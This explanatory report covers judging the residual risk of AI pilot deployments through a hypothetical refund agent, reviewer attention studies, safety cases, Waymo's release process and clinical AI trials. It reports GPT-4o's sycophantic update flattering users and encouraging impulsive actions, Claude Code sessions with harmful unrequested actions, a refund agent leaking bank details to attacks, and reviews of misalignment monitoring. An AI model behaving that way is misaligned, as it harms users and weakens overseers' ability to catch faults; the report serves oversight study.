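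Users who tire of prompts may also switch them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Refund reviewers probably can't change the software's settings, but they might approve cases in batches or share a shortcut for skipping the evidence.

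#### Rare targets

People also tend to miss things they seldom see. In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search for targets in artificial baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and other targets.

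Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

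The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. Reading a refund request also differs from searching an image. Still, about 1% of the refund agent's cases are bad, close to the share in the clinic. If the shop measured its 85% recall in a test where half the cases were bad, it should expect lower recall in daily work.

Very rare failures could be even harder to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Refund reviewers who see several frauds a day might still miss the rare reply that includes another customer's bank details.

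Researchers disagree about how easily people can avoid these misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, greatly reduced them by letting people correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses come from answering too quickly. The shop could copy this simply by holding each approved refund for ten minutes so that a reviewer can withdraw the approval. Other remedies have worked less well. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite experiments in which a forced delay before answering did not eliminate the effect and showing people which areas they hadn't looked at did not reduce it.

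### Inserting false cases to test attention

Airport security can measure screeners' attention during ordinary work. As Becker and colleagues describe, many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Supervisors use the results to monitor each screener, and anyone who falls below a set standard for the month must take remedial training.

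Becker and colleagues tested whether inserted targets also improve attention. They had 102 students look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In some sessions, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms.

In a later experiment, students searched for both T and O. The inserted displays mostly helped them find whichever letter appeared more often in those displays. Further tests suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, rather than from the feedback alone. If the same is true of refund reviews, inserting fake receipts will do little to help reviewers notice leaked bank details. The shop would have to insert examples of each failure it wants them to catch.

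Inserted cases also take up review time. If 30 of the 600 daily reviews are inserted cases, bad cases make up about 6% of what reviewers see instead of 1%, but reviewers have time for only 570 real cases. Recall would have to rise from 85% to about 89.5% just to keep containment at 31%. Inserting cases may also help less where review is already careful. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

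To measure reviewers' ordinary attention, the shop should insert only a few bad cases, as Evans and colleagues did. At two a day, reaching the 59 needed for a useful test of containment would take about a month. If the shop inserts 30 a day to keep reviewers alert, it has to keep inserting that many after expansion, because the measured recall applies only while reviewers see that many bad cases.

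### A trial of lighter review

Researchers can test whether less human review is safe by trying it and measuring the outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists normally read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect signs of cancer.

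The AI group needed 61,248 readings, compared with 109,692 in the standard group, a reduction of 44%. The other results were at least as good:

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

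The trial's main outcome was the number of cancers found between screenings, because these include cancers the radiologists missed. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20% with AI. They found 12% fewer such cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result met their standard but did not show that AI reduced the number of these cancers.

This is strong evidence that one carefully chosen form of lighter review can work. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software assigned second readings according to risk, not at random. The trial can't separate the effect of fewer readings from that of the software's help in detecting cancer. The researchers had to follow the women for up to two years to count the cancers found between screenings, and few AI pilots last that long.

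The shop could test this on a small scale by randomly assigning half of the pilot's cases to full review and half to review of flagged cases only. An auditor would later check both groups without knowing which was which. In 30 days each group would have 4,500 cases and about 45 bad refunds. If full review stopped 85% of them and flagged review stopped 72%, about 7 bad refunds would get through under full review and 13 under flagged review, too few to tell the two arrangements apart reliably. The shop would need a longer trial or enough seeded cases in each group.

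### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

Many organisations consider a system safe if it has a "human in the loop", a person who reviews its decisions. They expect the reviewer to recognise harmful proposals and stop them before they take effect, and they expect someone to be accountable if something still goes wrong. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the US.

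Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and rejects this reasoning. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies give agencies a false sense of security about faulty or controversial systems. In his view, they also let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green has since cited workload as one reason people struggle with this oversight, saying that they are "on a tight schedule" with many cases (quoted in the Ford School's *In the Media*, 2025).

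In the refund scenario, human review could create a harmful false sense of security. If the shop expanded because a human was "in the loop", but reviewers checked only a sample, its expected loss would be nearly four times the expected loss at the pilot's volume with no review.

Responsibility can also shift in the way Green describes. A refund reviewer with four minutes per case makes 120 decisions a day. When a bad refund gets through, the reviewer's name is in the log, even though managers set the workload and the supplier built the agent.

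Human review sometimes works. In the Swedish trial, radiologists working with AI detected more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. This is consistent with Green's view, because he does not conclude that oversight always fails. He wants agencies to support any proposed form of oversight with empirical evidence, such as this trial.

Imperfect review is better than none if the system's scope stays fixed and the reviewers would otherwise be idle. But review costs money, and the shop might prevent more harm by spending it on better automatic checks. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for examination. Sessions in which users approved actions themselves contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested 6.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for sessions that used an automatic classifier. Users chose which mode to work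 in, and an AI model graded the sessions, so differences in the work or in the grading may explain part of the gap.

Besides catching errors, people can hear appeals, make exceptions for unusual cases and explain decisions to customers. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't require a person to approve every refund. An appeals desk with time to investigate may help a wrongly refused customer more than a reviewer who spent a few seconds on the original decision.

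Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with their approval. A shop has no equivalent of democratic approval for its refund software, but its committee could still require evidence by refusing to count human review as a control until the team has measured recall at the workload reviewers would face after expansion.

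The committee could also reserve careful review for the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage. Anthropic recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with its automatic classifier on. For the shop, the high-stakes decisions might be unusually large refunds and any request to change where the money goes. With fewer cases to read, reviewers could spend ten or fifteen minutes on each instead of four.

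## Judging the risk that remains

By the end of the pilot, the shop has 9,000 cases without a leak, an attack success rate, a log of near misses, the results of a test with seeded cases and a measure of how many bad refunds its reviewers catch. The committee can't add these results together, but it has to turn them into one judgement of residual risk before it can compare that risk with the limits the shop set in advance.

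### Scores, thresholds and arguments

The simplest method is a single score. The team rates the agent on several qualities, averages the ratings and compares the average with a pass mark. Suppose it does this for two versions of the refund agent, with a pass mark of 80:

| Quality | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 98 | 84 |
| Speed | 96 | 82 |
| Customer satisfaction | 97 | 80 |
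| Cost | 95 | 83 |
| Share of attacks on bank details that fail | 40 | 90 |
| Average | 85.2 | 83.8 |

Both versions pass, and version A scores higher even though it leaks bank details in 60% of attacks. Its speed and low cost make up for this in the average, but they don't reduce the harm to a customer whose details it leaks. If the team gave bank details double weight, version A would drop to 77.7 and fail, while version B would rise to 84.8. The result therefore depends on the weights the team chooses.

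Minimum thresholds prevent this kind of compensation. If the agent must resist at least 85% of attacks on bank details, version A fails however fast it is. But good systems can fail too. Suppose an agent is good enough in twelve respects and has a 95% chance of passing a test of each. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all twelve is 0.95^12, or about 54%. Larger tests reduce this problem but cost more. Thresholds also cover only the harms that someone thought to list.

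The third method is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, later adopted them. A safety case can include scores and thresholds, but it must also explain why they support the conclusion.

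### A safety case for the refund agent

Many safety cases have three elements, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "The agent will leak bank details at most once a year." Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

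People often leave out the argument connecting evidence to a claim. "The pilot had no leaks" is evidence, but the team would also have to explain how 9,000 clean cases support a claim about 600,060 cases a year. It couldn't do so, because a clean pilot of that size is consistent with about 200 leaks a year. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a published template for AI safety cases, which gives evidence but no argument for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

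Suppose the shop now proposes to expand with a $100 refund limit and automated checks that send suspicious cases to reviewers. It also removes the agent's access to bank details. Its main claim is that the residual risk at 1,644 cases a day is within its limits, and it divides this into four smaller claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad refunds cost at most $300,000 a year | The loss depends on how many unsafe attempts occur, how many get through and how much each costs | Audits of the pilot, 30 seeded cases and the $100 limit | Fraudsters may make more requests |
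| The agent leaks bank details at most once a year | It can't reveal details that it can't read | Tests of its access rights | Customers may type their details into messages |
| Customers can get wrongful refusals corrected | A clerk reconsiders every appeal | Results of appeals in the pilot | Some customers never appeal |
| Staff can stop the agent within an hour | Someone with access to the off switch is always on duty | Timed drills, including at night | A drill may be easier than a real emergency |

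The claim about cost combines two uncertain measurements. Suppose audits found 90 unsafe attempts among the 9,000 cases, and the controls caught 22 of the 30 seeded cases. If the limit reduces the average loss to $100, the best estimate is:

600,060 × 1% × 8/30 × $100 ≈ $160,000 a year

Both measurements could be too favourable. At 95% confidence, unsafe attempts could make up as much as 1.19% of cases, and containment could be as low as 57%. Together, these figures give a loss of about $307,000, which exceeds the limit. But if the errors in the two measurements are independent, both are unlikely to be too favourable by that much. A standard approximation that combines the uncertainties gives an upper bound of roughly $270,000, so the claim just passes. The team should choose both the method and the limit in advance.

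A traditional safety case stays largely settled until the next design change, but Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier's model update can undermine the safety case for an AI system. For the refund agent, the claim about access to bank details may still hold after an update, because it depends on the payment system. The team would have to re-examine the claim about bad refunds.

### How Waymo approves a release

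*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's release process, one of the most detailed public examples of how a company combines evidence. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the same review to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles, all of which change the scope or the system.

Waymo uses twelve criteria. They fall roughly into three groups:

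| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering and security | System safety; cybersecurity; verification that the system meets its requirements |
| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collisions; stops and delays; road rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations that could cause severe injury |
| Finding and handling problems | Worst plausible severity of known bugs; management of remaining risks; monitoring of cars in service |

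Waymo tests how well its driving system avoids collisions in conflicts that other road users start, and compares it with a reference such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. The minimum score differs between groups of scenarios. Waymo also uses real and simulated events to predict the number of collisions per million miles, and compares the rate at each level of severity with a human benchmark. Finally, it looks at how often its engineers discover new situations that could cause severe injury. If they keep finding new ones, there are probably more that nobody has found.

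Waymo also checks the engineering work rather than just the car, including whether engineers have completed their safety analyses and dealt with serious bugs on time. A car could perform well in every driving test and still have a hardware fault that no one has examined.

#### Who decides, and on what basis

At Waymo, three levels of staff share responsibility. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision and is accountable for it. The board also approves the targets, and Waymo fixes or reconfirms them before each round of evaluation.

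Waymo weighs the twelve results qualitatively because Favarò and colleagues consider it impossible at present to add up risks from so many different sources. No criterion formally outranks the others, and one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases or restricted existing services.

This flexibility is useful because, as the 54% calculation suggests, a strict rule would often reject a sound release over one unlucky test. But it could also let a board excuse a result it should take seriously. Outsiders can't tell which happens, because the paper doesn't give the targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, and they refer readers to other publications on how Waymo sets some of its targets. They all wrote the paper as Waymo employees, so it is better evidence of how the company intends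 to decide than of how well it decides.

#### Approval with limits

Waymo's approval covers how a release goes into service as well as whether it does. The Safety Board can adjust:

- the driving conditions that the release covers, such as whether it may operate in denser fog
- the pace at which the release spreads through the fleet and to each location
- the maximum mileage for the fleet
- the distribution of that mileage between locations

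A mileage limit controls risk even when the failure rate is uncertain. Suppose the evidence rules out a rate above one serious injury per 5 million miles. If the board allows 500,000 miles, the expected number of serious injuries is at most 0.1, and the company can check its predictions before the board allows more. Dividing the miles among cities also helps because conditions differ. A release might cover a certain intensity of rain that is common in one city and rare in another, so the board could allow more miles in the city where it has less doubt about the weather.

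### The freeway recall

Waymo added freeway rides for the public in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The following spring, its cars drove into freeway construction zones. The dates appear in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator:

- 11 and 19 April: Six cars passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it identified and responded to closures.
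- 18 May: Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- 8 June: The Safety Board, which had asked for more information a week earlier, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

Some cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, while others had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In its July update to NHTSA, Waymo reported that new software improved both behaviours and made cars slow down if they detected they might be in a construction zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had the software by 29 June.

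The problem returned, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite the corrective actions. Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that three cars had entered a closure near Burlingame and that the department also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Waymo said the Burlingame incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

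Waymo's monitoring worked well in May, when the company restricted freeway driving within a day, but the company was less successful at judging whether its repairs were sufficient. The April measures dealt with planned closures, but the cars in May entered construction zones in a different way. The June software addressed both known causes, yet more cars entered a closure in the autumn. To judge a repair, a company needs evidence about the whole class of failure, including versions that have not happened yet.

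An overall collision rate would not have captured the incidents near Burlingame, because by Waymo's account the cars hit nothing. Waymo's criteria also cover near collisions and road rules, so its review could in principle have revealed the weakness. It isn't publicly known whether Waymo missed the weakness in its review before the freeway launch or judged it acceptable.

### Why the reason for a low risk matters

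Developers can conclude that risk is low on very different grounds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a structured argument about misalignment, which broadly means that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. The argument's eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is low.

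The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

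Anthropic and METR therefore gave the same rating for partly different reasons. This may not matter much for the models METR assessed, but it matters for their successors. Safeguards that keep the risk low may still do so with a somewhat more capable model, but if the risk is low because of the model's own limitations, the next upgrade could remove those limitations.

Anthropic acknowledges in its report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Its rating of the risk from misalignment has already changed from February, when it was "very low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's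 early warning threshold.

The refund pilot has the same problem in a simpler form. Its expected loss was low because its volume was low, and expansion removes exactly that reason. A committee can check each ground against the change it is considering:

| Why the risk is low | Changes that could undermine the finding |
|---|---|
| The system is unable to cause the harm | A more capable model, new tools or more authority |
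| Controls stop the harm | Higher volume, less review or new kinds of attack |
| Few people or cases are exposed | Expansion |
| The system rarely attempts anything harmful | A new model, new instructions or unfamiliar cases |

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

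The company gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not asked the experts to look for it specifically.

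OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good measurements because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The release ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

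The A/B test was weak evidence on this question because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. A sycophantic model could therefore do well in both training and the A/B test for the same reason. The expert testers were the only ones who might notice a problem.

A rough calculation shows how a committee might weigh such different evidence. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious behavioural flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of flawed updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 25%. Suppose also that users like 80% of flawed updates and 90% of sound ones, whatever the testers think. After a good A/B test, the chance of a flaw is:

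(0.10 × 0.60 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 23%

The good result reduced the chance of a flaw by only about two percentage points, however many users took part. A result is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would have been much less likely to produce it. The numbers here are invented, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers worry about updates that turn out to be fine. If they worry about most of those updates, their unease is only weak evidence of a flaw.

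OpenAI could also have delayed the launch to find out what the testers had noticed. The testers might have been able to describe it well enough for someone to write a test. With a 23% chance of a serious flaw and hundreds of millions of users, even a delay of several weeks could have been worthwhile.

OpenAI said it would treat problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. The company had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it concluded that no launch is "small".

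### The objection from wishful reading

Waymo's board and OpenAI's launch team both had to weigh conflicting evidence without a formula. Critics can fairly object that this makes it easy for people to see what they want to see. Every piece of evidence has some flaw, so a committee that wants to expand deployment can, in good faith, dwell on the flaws in the bad results and overlook those in the good ones.

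A safety case can also merely endorse a decision someone has already made, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". They think AI developers risk this when they write the argument only at deployment. Aviation engineers, they point out, argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development.

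A formula wouldn't remove the problem, because someone would still have to choose the weights, as the example of the two refund agents showed. But three precautions can reduce the problem.

#### Targets set in advance

Setting targets in advance protects the judgement, just as it protects the risk limit. Waymo does this, although outsiders can't check it. It works only for harms that someone anticipated, and OpenAI had no target for sycophancy.

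The committee can partly make up for this by allowing itself to reject a proposal that meets every target if something else looks wrong, but not to approve one that misses a target for severe harm. This rule would sometimes block a good system, so the shop should reserve such strict targets for the few harms that matter most and make the tests for them large enough to be fair.

#### Independent reviewers

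People who didn't build the system have less reason to defend it. At Waymo, certified safety experts who didn't develop or run the release methods lead the team that writes the safety case, and another independent reviewer checks the case for bias. These reviewers may know the system well, but they all work for the same company as the people who want to launch it.

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR, an outside organisation, publicly disputed this argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluding that the report did not adequately support the claim.

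Outside reviewers still depend on what the company lets them see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR had much wider access for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But as METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take more of that study on trust.

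A company can also ask a second team to argue that the system is dangerous, in what some AI researchers call a risk case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, noting that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. For a refund agent, it might be enough to have one person outside the project spend a few days looking for the best reasons not to expand.

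#### Recorded dissent

A vague worry can easily get lost before it reaches the person making the decision. One of the shop's reviewers might say that the agent "seems too eager to believe people", and the committee might hear only that reviewers were broadly satisfied. The team should record the worry in the reviewer's own words, what evidence would settle it, and what the team did in response. The executive should read this record before deciding.

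A release can go ahead despite dissent. If one uneasy person could always stop it, few releases would happen, and colleagues might press people to keep their doubts to themselves. Because the dissent is recorded, the committee has to answer it. The record also lets the shop learn whose doubts turn out to be right, which would help it put real numbers into a calculation like the one for GPT-4o.

### What a residual-risk statement should contain

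The judgement should end in a short written statement that someone outside the project can check. It needs to specify where each control operates and how well it works. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The classifiers gave no protection there, however well they did in tests.

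For the refund agent, the statement might contain:

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scope and version | The agent pays refunds of up to $100, and reviewers decide flagged cases; 1,644 cases a day; the model and instructions that the shop tested |
| Harms and who bears them | Bad refunds cost the shop money; leaks and wrongful refusals harm customers |
| Limits | $300,000 a year in bad refunds and one leak a year, with the date and the name of whoever set each limit |
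| Estimate and uncertainty | Bad refunds: best estimate $160,000 a year, upper bound about $270,000 |
| Controls | The checks and reviewers together caught 22 of 30 seeded cases; the checks run on every request, including those by phone |
| Why the risk is low | Mainly the $100 limit and the lack of access to bank details |
| What would undermine the finding | A higher refund limit, a new model, or unsafe attempts reaching 2% of cases |
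| Evidence against expansion | The agent opened the wrong customer's record about 100 times in the pilot |
| Unknowns | Whether fraudsters will make more requests when they learn about the limit |
| Dissent | One reviewer considers 30 seeded cases too few; the team's reply |
| Responsibility and expiry | The author, the independent reviewer, the executive who accepts the risk, and the date when the statement expires |

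The estimates should be numbers where possible. Anthropic claims, for example, that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive but unknown misalignment. One reader could take that to mean 55% and another 80%, so their estimates of the chance of failure would be 45% and 20%. If nobody can estimate a risk precisely, the shop can give a range and explain its basis. If it has no basis even for a range, it should list the risk among the unknowns, so the executive can see that the shop would be accepting it without an estimate.

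## Expanding, extending, changing or stopping the pilot

The executive who reads the shop's residual-risk statement still has to decide whether to expand, extend, change or stop the pilot. A legal prohibition determines that decision however much money the agent saves, while a disappointing result from a small test may only call for a larger test. It helps to set the order of the questions before the results arrive.

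### An order for the decision

The committee can work down this list and act on the first item that applies:

1. A law or company policy prohibits the use, or the evidence shows that a severe harm would exceed its separate limit. The company stops the use, or changes the proposal if a narrower scope would remove the problem.
2. Evidence is missing that could still decide the matter. The company extends the pilot at its present scope to collect it.
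3. The proposal fails the risk test or the value test. The company changes it, or stops if nobody has a better design.
4. The proposal passes both tests at the proposed scope. The company expands.

A proposal passes the value test if its measured benefits exceed its full costs, including the cost of human review.

Prohibitions and severe harms come first so that savings can't outweigh them. Srivastava gives the invented case of a tool for payment disputes that would process cardholders' data without a lawful basis, which no pilot result could fix. A severe harm should also interrupt the pilot. If the refund agent leaks bank details in its second week, the shop should pause the pilot, because extending it would expose more customers.

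Missing evidence is considered before the tests because it is easy to treat a missing result as a pass. An independent review found that an earlier version of Srivastava's software had done this. The software approved one expansion because the plan assumed that an untested check caught every unsafe action. In another case, it let an assumed catch rate override a test in which the controls caught none of 59 seeded cases.

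Expansion requires both a value test and a risk test because they measure different things. Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). In the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. That is evidence of value, but a risk test would also have to establish that callers who urgently needed a nurse still reached one quickly.

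### Shown to be unsafe or not shown to be safe

The refund agent's controls must stop at least 75% of unsafe attempts. They caught 17 of 20 seeded cases, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 96%, so the shop should test more cases. If the controls catch only 100 of 200, even the upper bound is about 56%, well below the requirement, and the shop should improve the controls or reduce the scope rather than run more tests.

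The shop may not expand in either situation, but confusing the two leads to mistakes. A team that redesigns its controls after 17 out of 20 may discard something that works. Asking for another month after 100 out of 200 delays a decision the team could make today.

### Where Srivastava's order differs

Srivastava also starts with prohibitions and vetoes, but he checks for most failed tests before he checks for missing evidence. He first sets aside incomplete proposals and extends the pilot if the evidence about value is contradictory. He then rejects proposals that fail on value or risk, expands those that pass both, and extends the pilot in all other cases.

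The two orders usually agree, because the list above counts evidence as missing only if it could still change the outcome. They differ in two situations:

| Situation | Order above | Srivastava |
|---|---|---|
| Risk test failed, no usable evidence of value | Change | Change |
| Risk test passed, too little evidence of value | Extend | Extend |
| Risk test failed, contradictory evidence of value | Change | Extend |
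| Reviewers would check 600 of 1,644 cases, and the shop has tested them only at the pilot's volume | Change | Extend |

In the last situation, Srivastava's software recommends extending the pilot because the test results don't apply at the proposed volume. But reviewers who read 600 of 1,644 cases could stop at most 36% of bad refunds, even if they never made a mistake. The shop needs to stop 75%, so no test of the reviewers could justify the plan. Extending the pilot would make sense only if the shop suspected that unsafe attempts were much rarer than the assumed 1%.

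### A change: AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check these clinicians' notes for mistakes.

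In the first version, released in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. Penda audited 100 cases. One had too little documentation to assess, and the reviewers judged none of the other 99 responses unsafe, though the true rate of unsafe responses could still be as high as 3%. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, so Penda decided to change the design.

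The second version ran in the background and checked the notes whenever a clinician finished a section. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell offered optional advice, and a red alert stayed on screen until the clinician acknowledged it. The clinician still made every decision. Early versions produced too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts to keep clinicians from learning to ignore alerts.

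From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in shadow mode, so the team could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits.

In the first month, so many clinicians used the tool at once that responses became too slow to be useful, a problem that hadn't appeared in pre-launch testing. Penda rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. It also found that clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't.

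A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Compared with their colleagues, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

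In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. A committee meeting at the end of February would have had little reason to expand the pilot. Penda later got a much better result from the same underlying model by changing the software and the training.

#### The later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether patients did better when their clinicians had AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering a harmful error. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for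 differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Independent doctors reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% of them. The original audit found no such advice in 99 responses, which covered all kinds of feedback. No serious harm in the trial was linked to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

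The trial is consistent with the earlier study, which also found no significant difference in how patients said they felt eight days later. Many mistakes in a patient's notes never affect recovery. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, and it was sized to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was an optimistic effect to expect.

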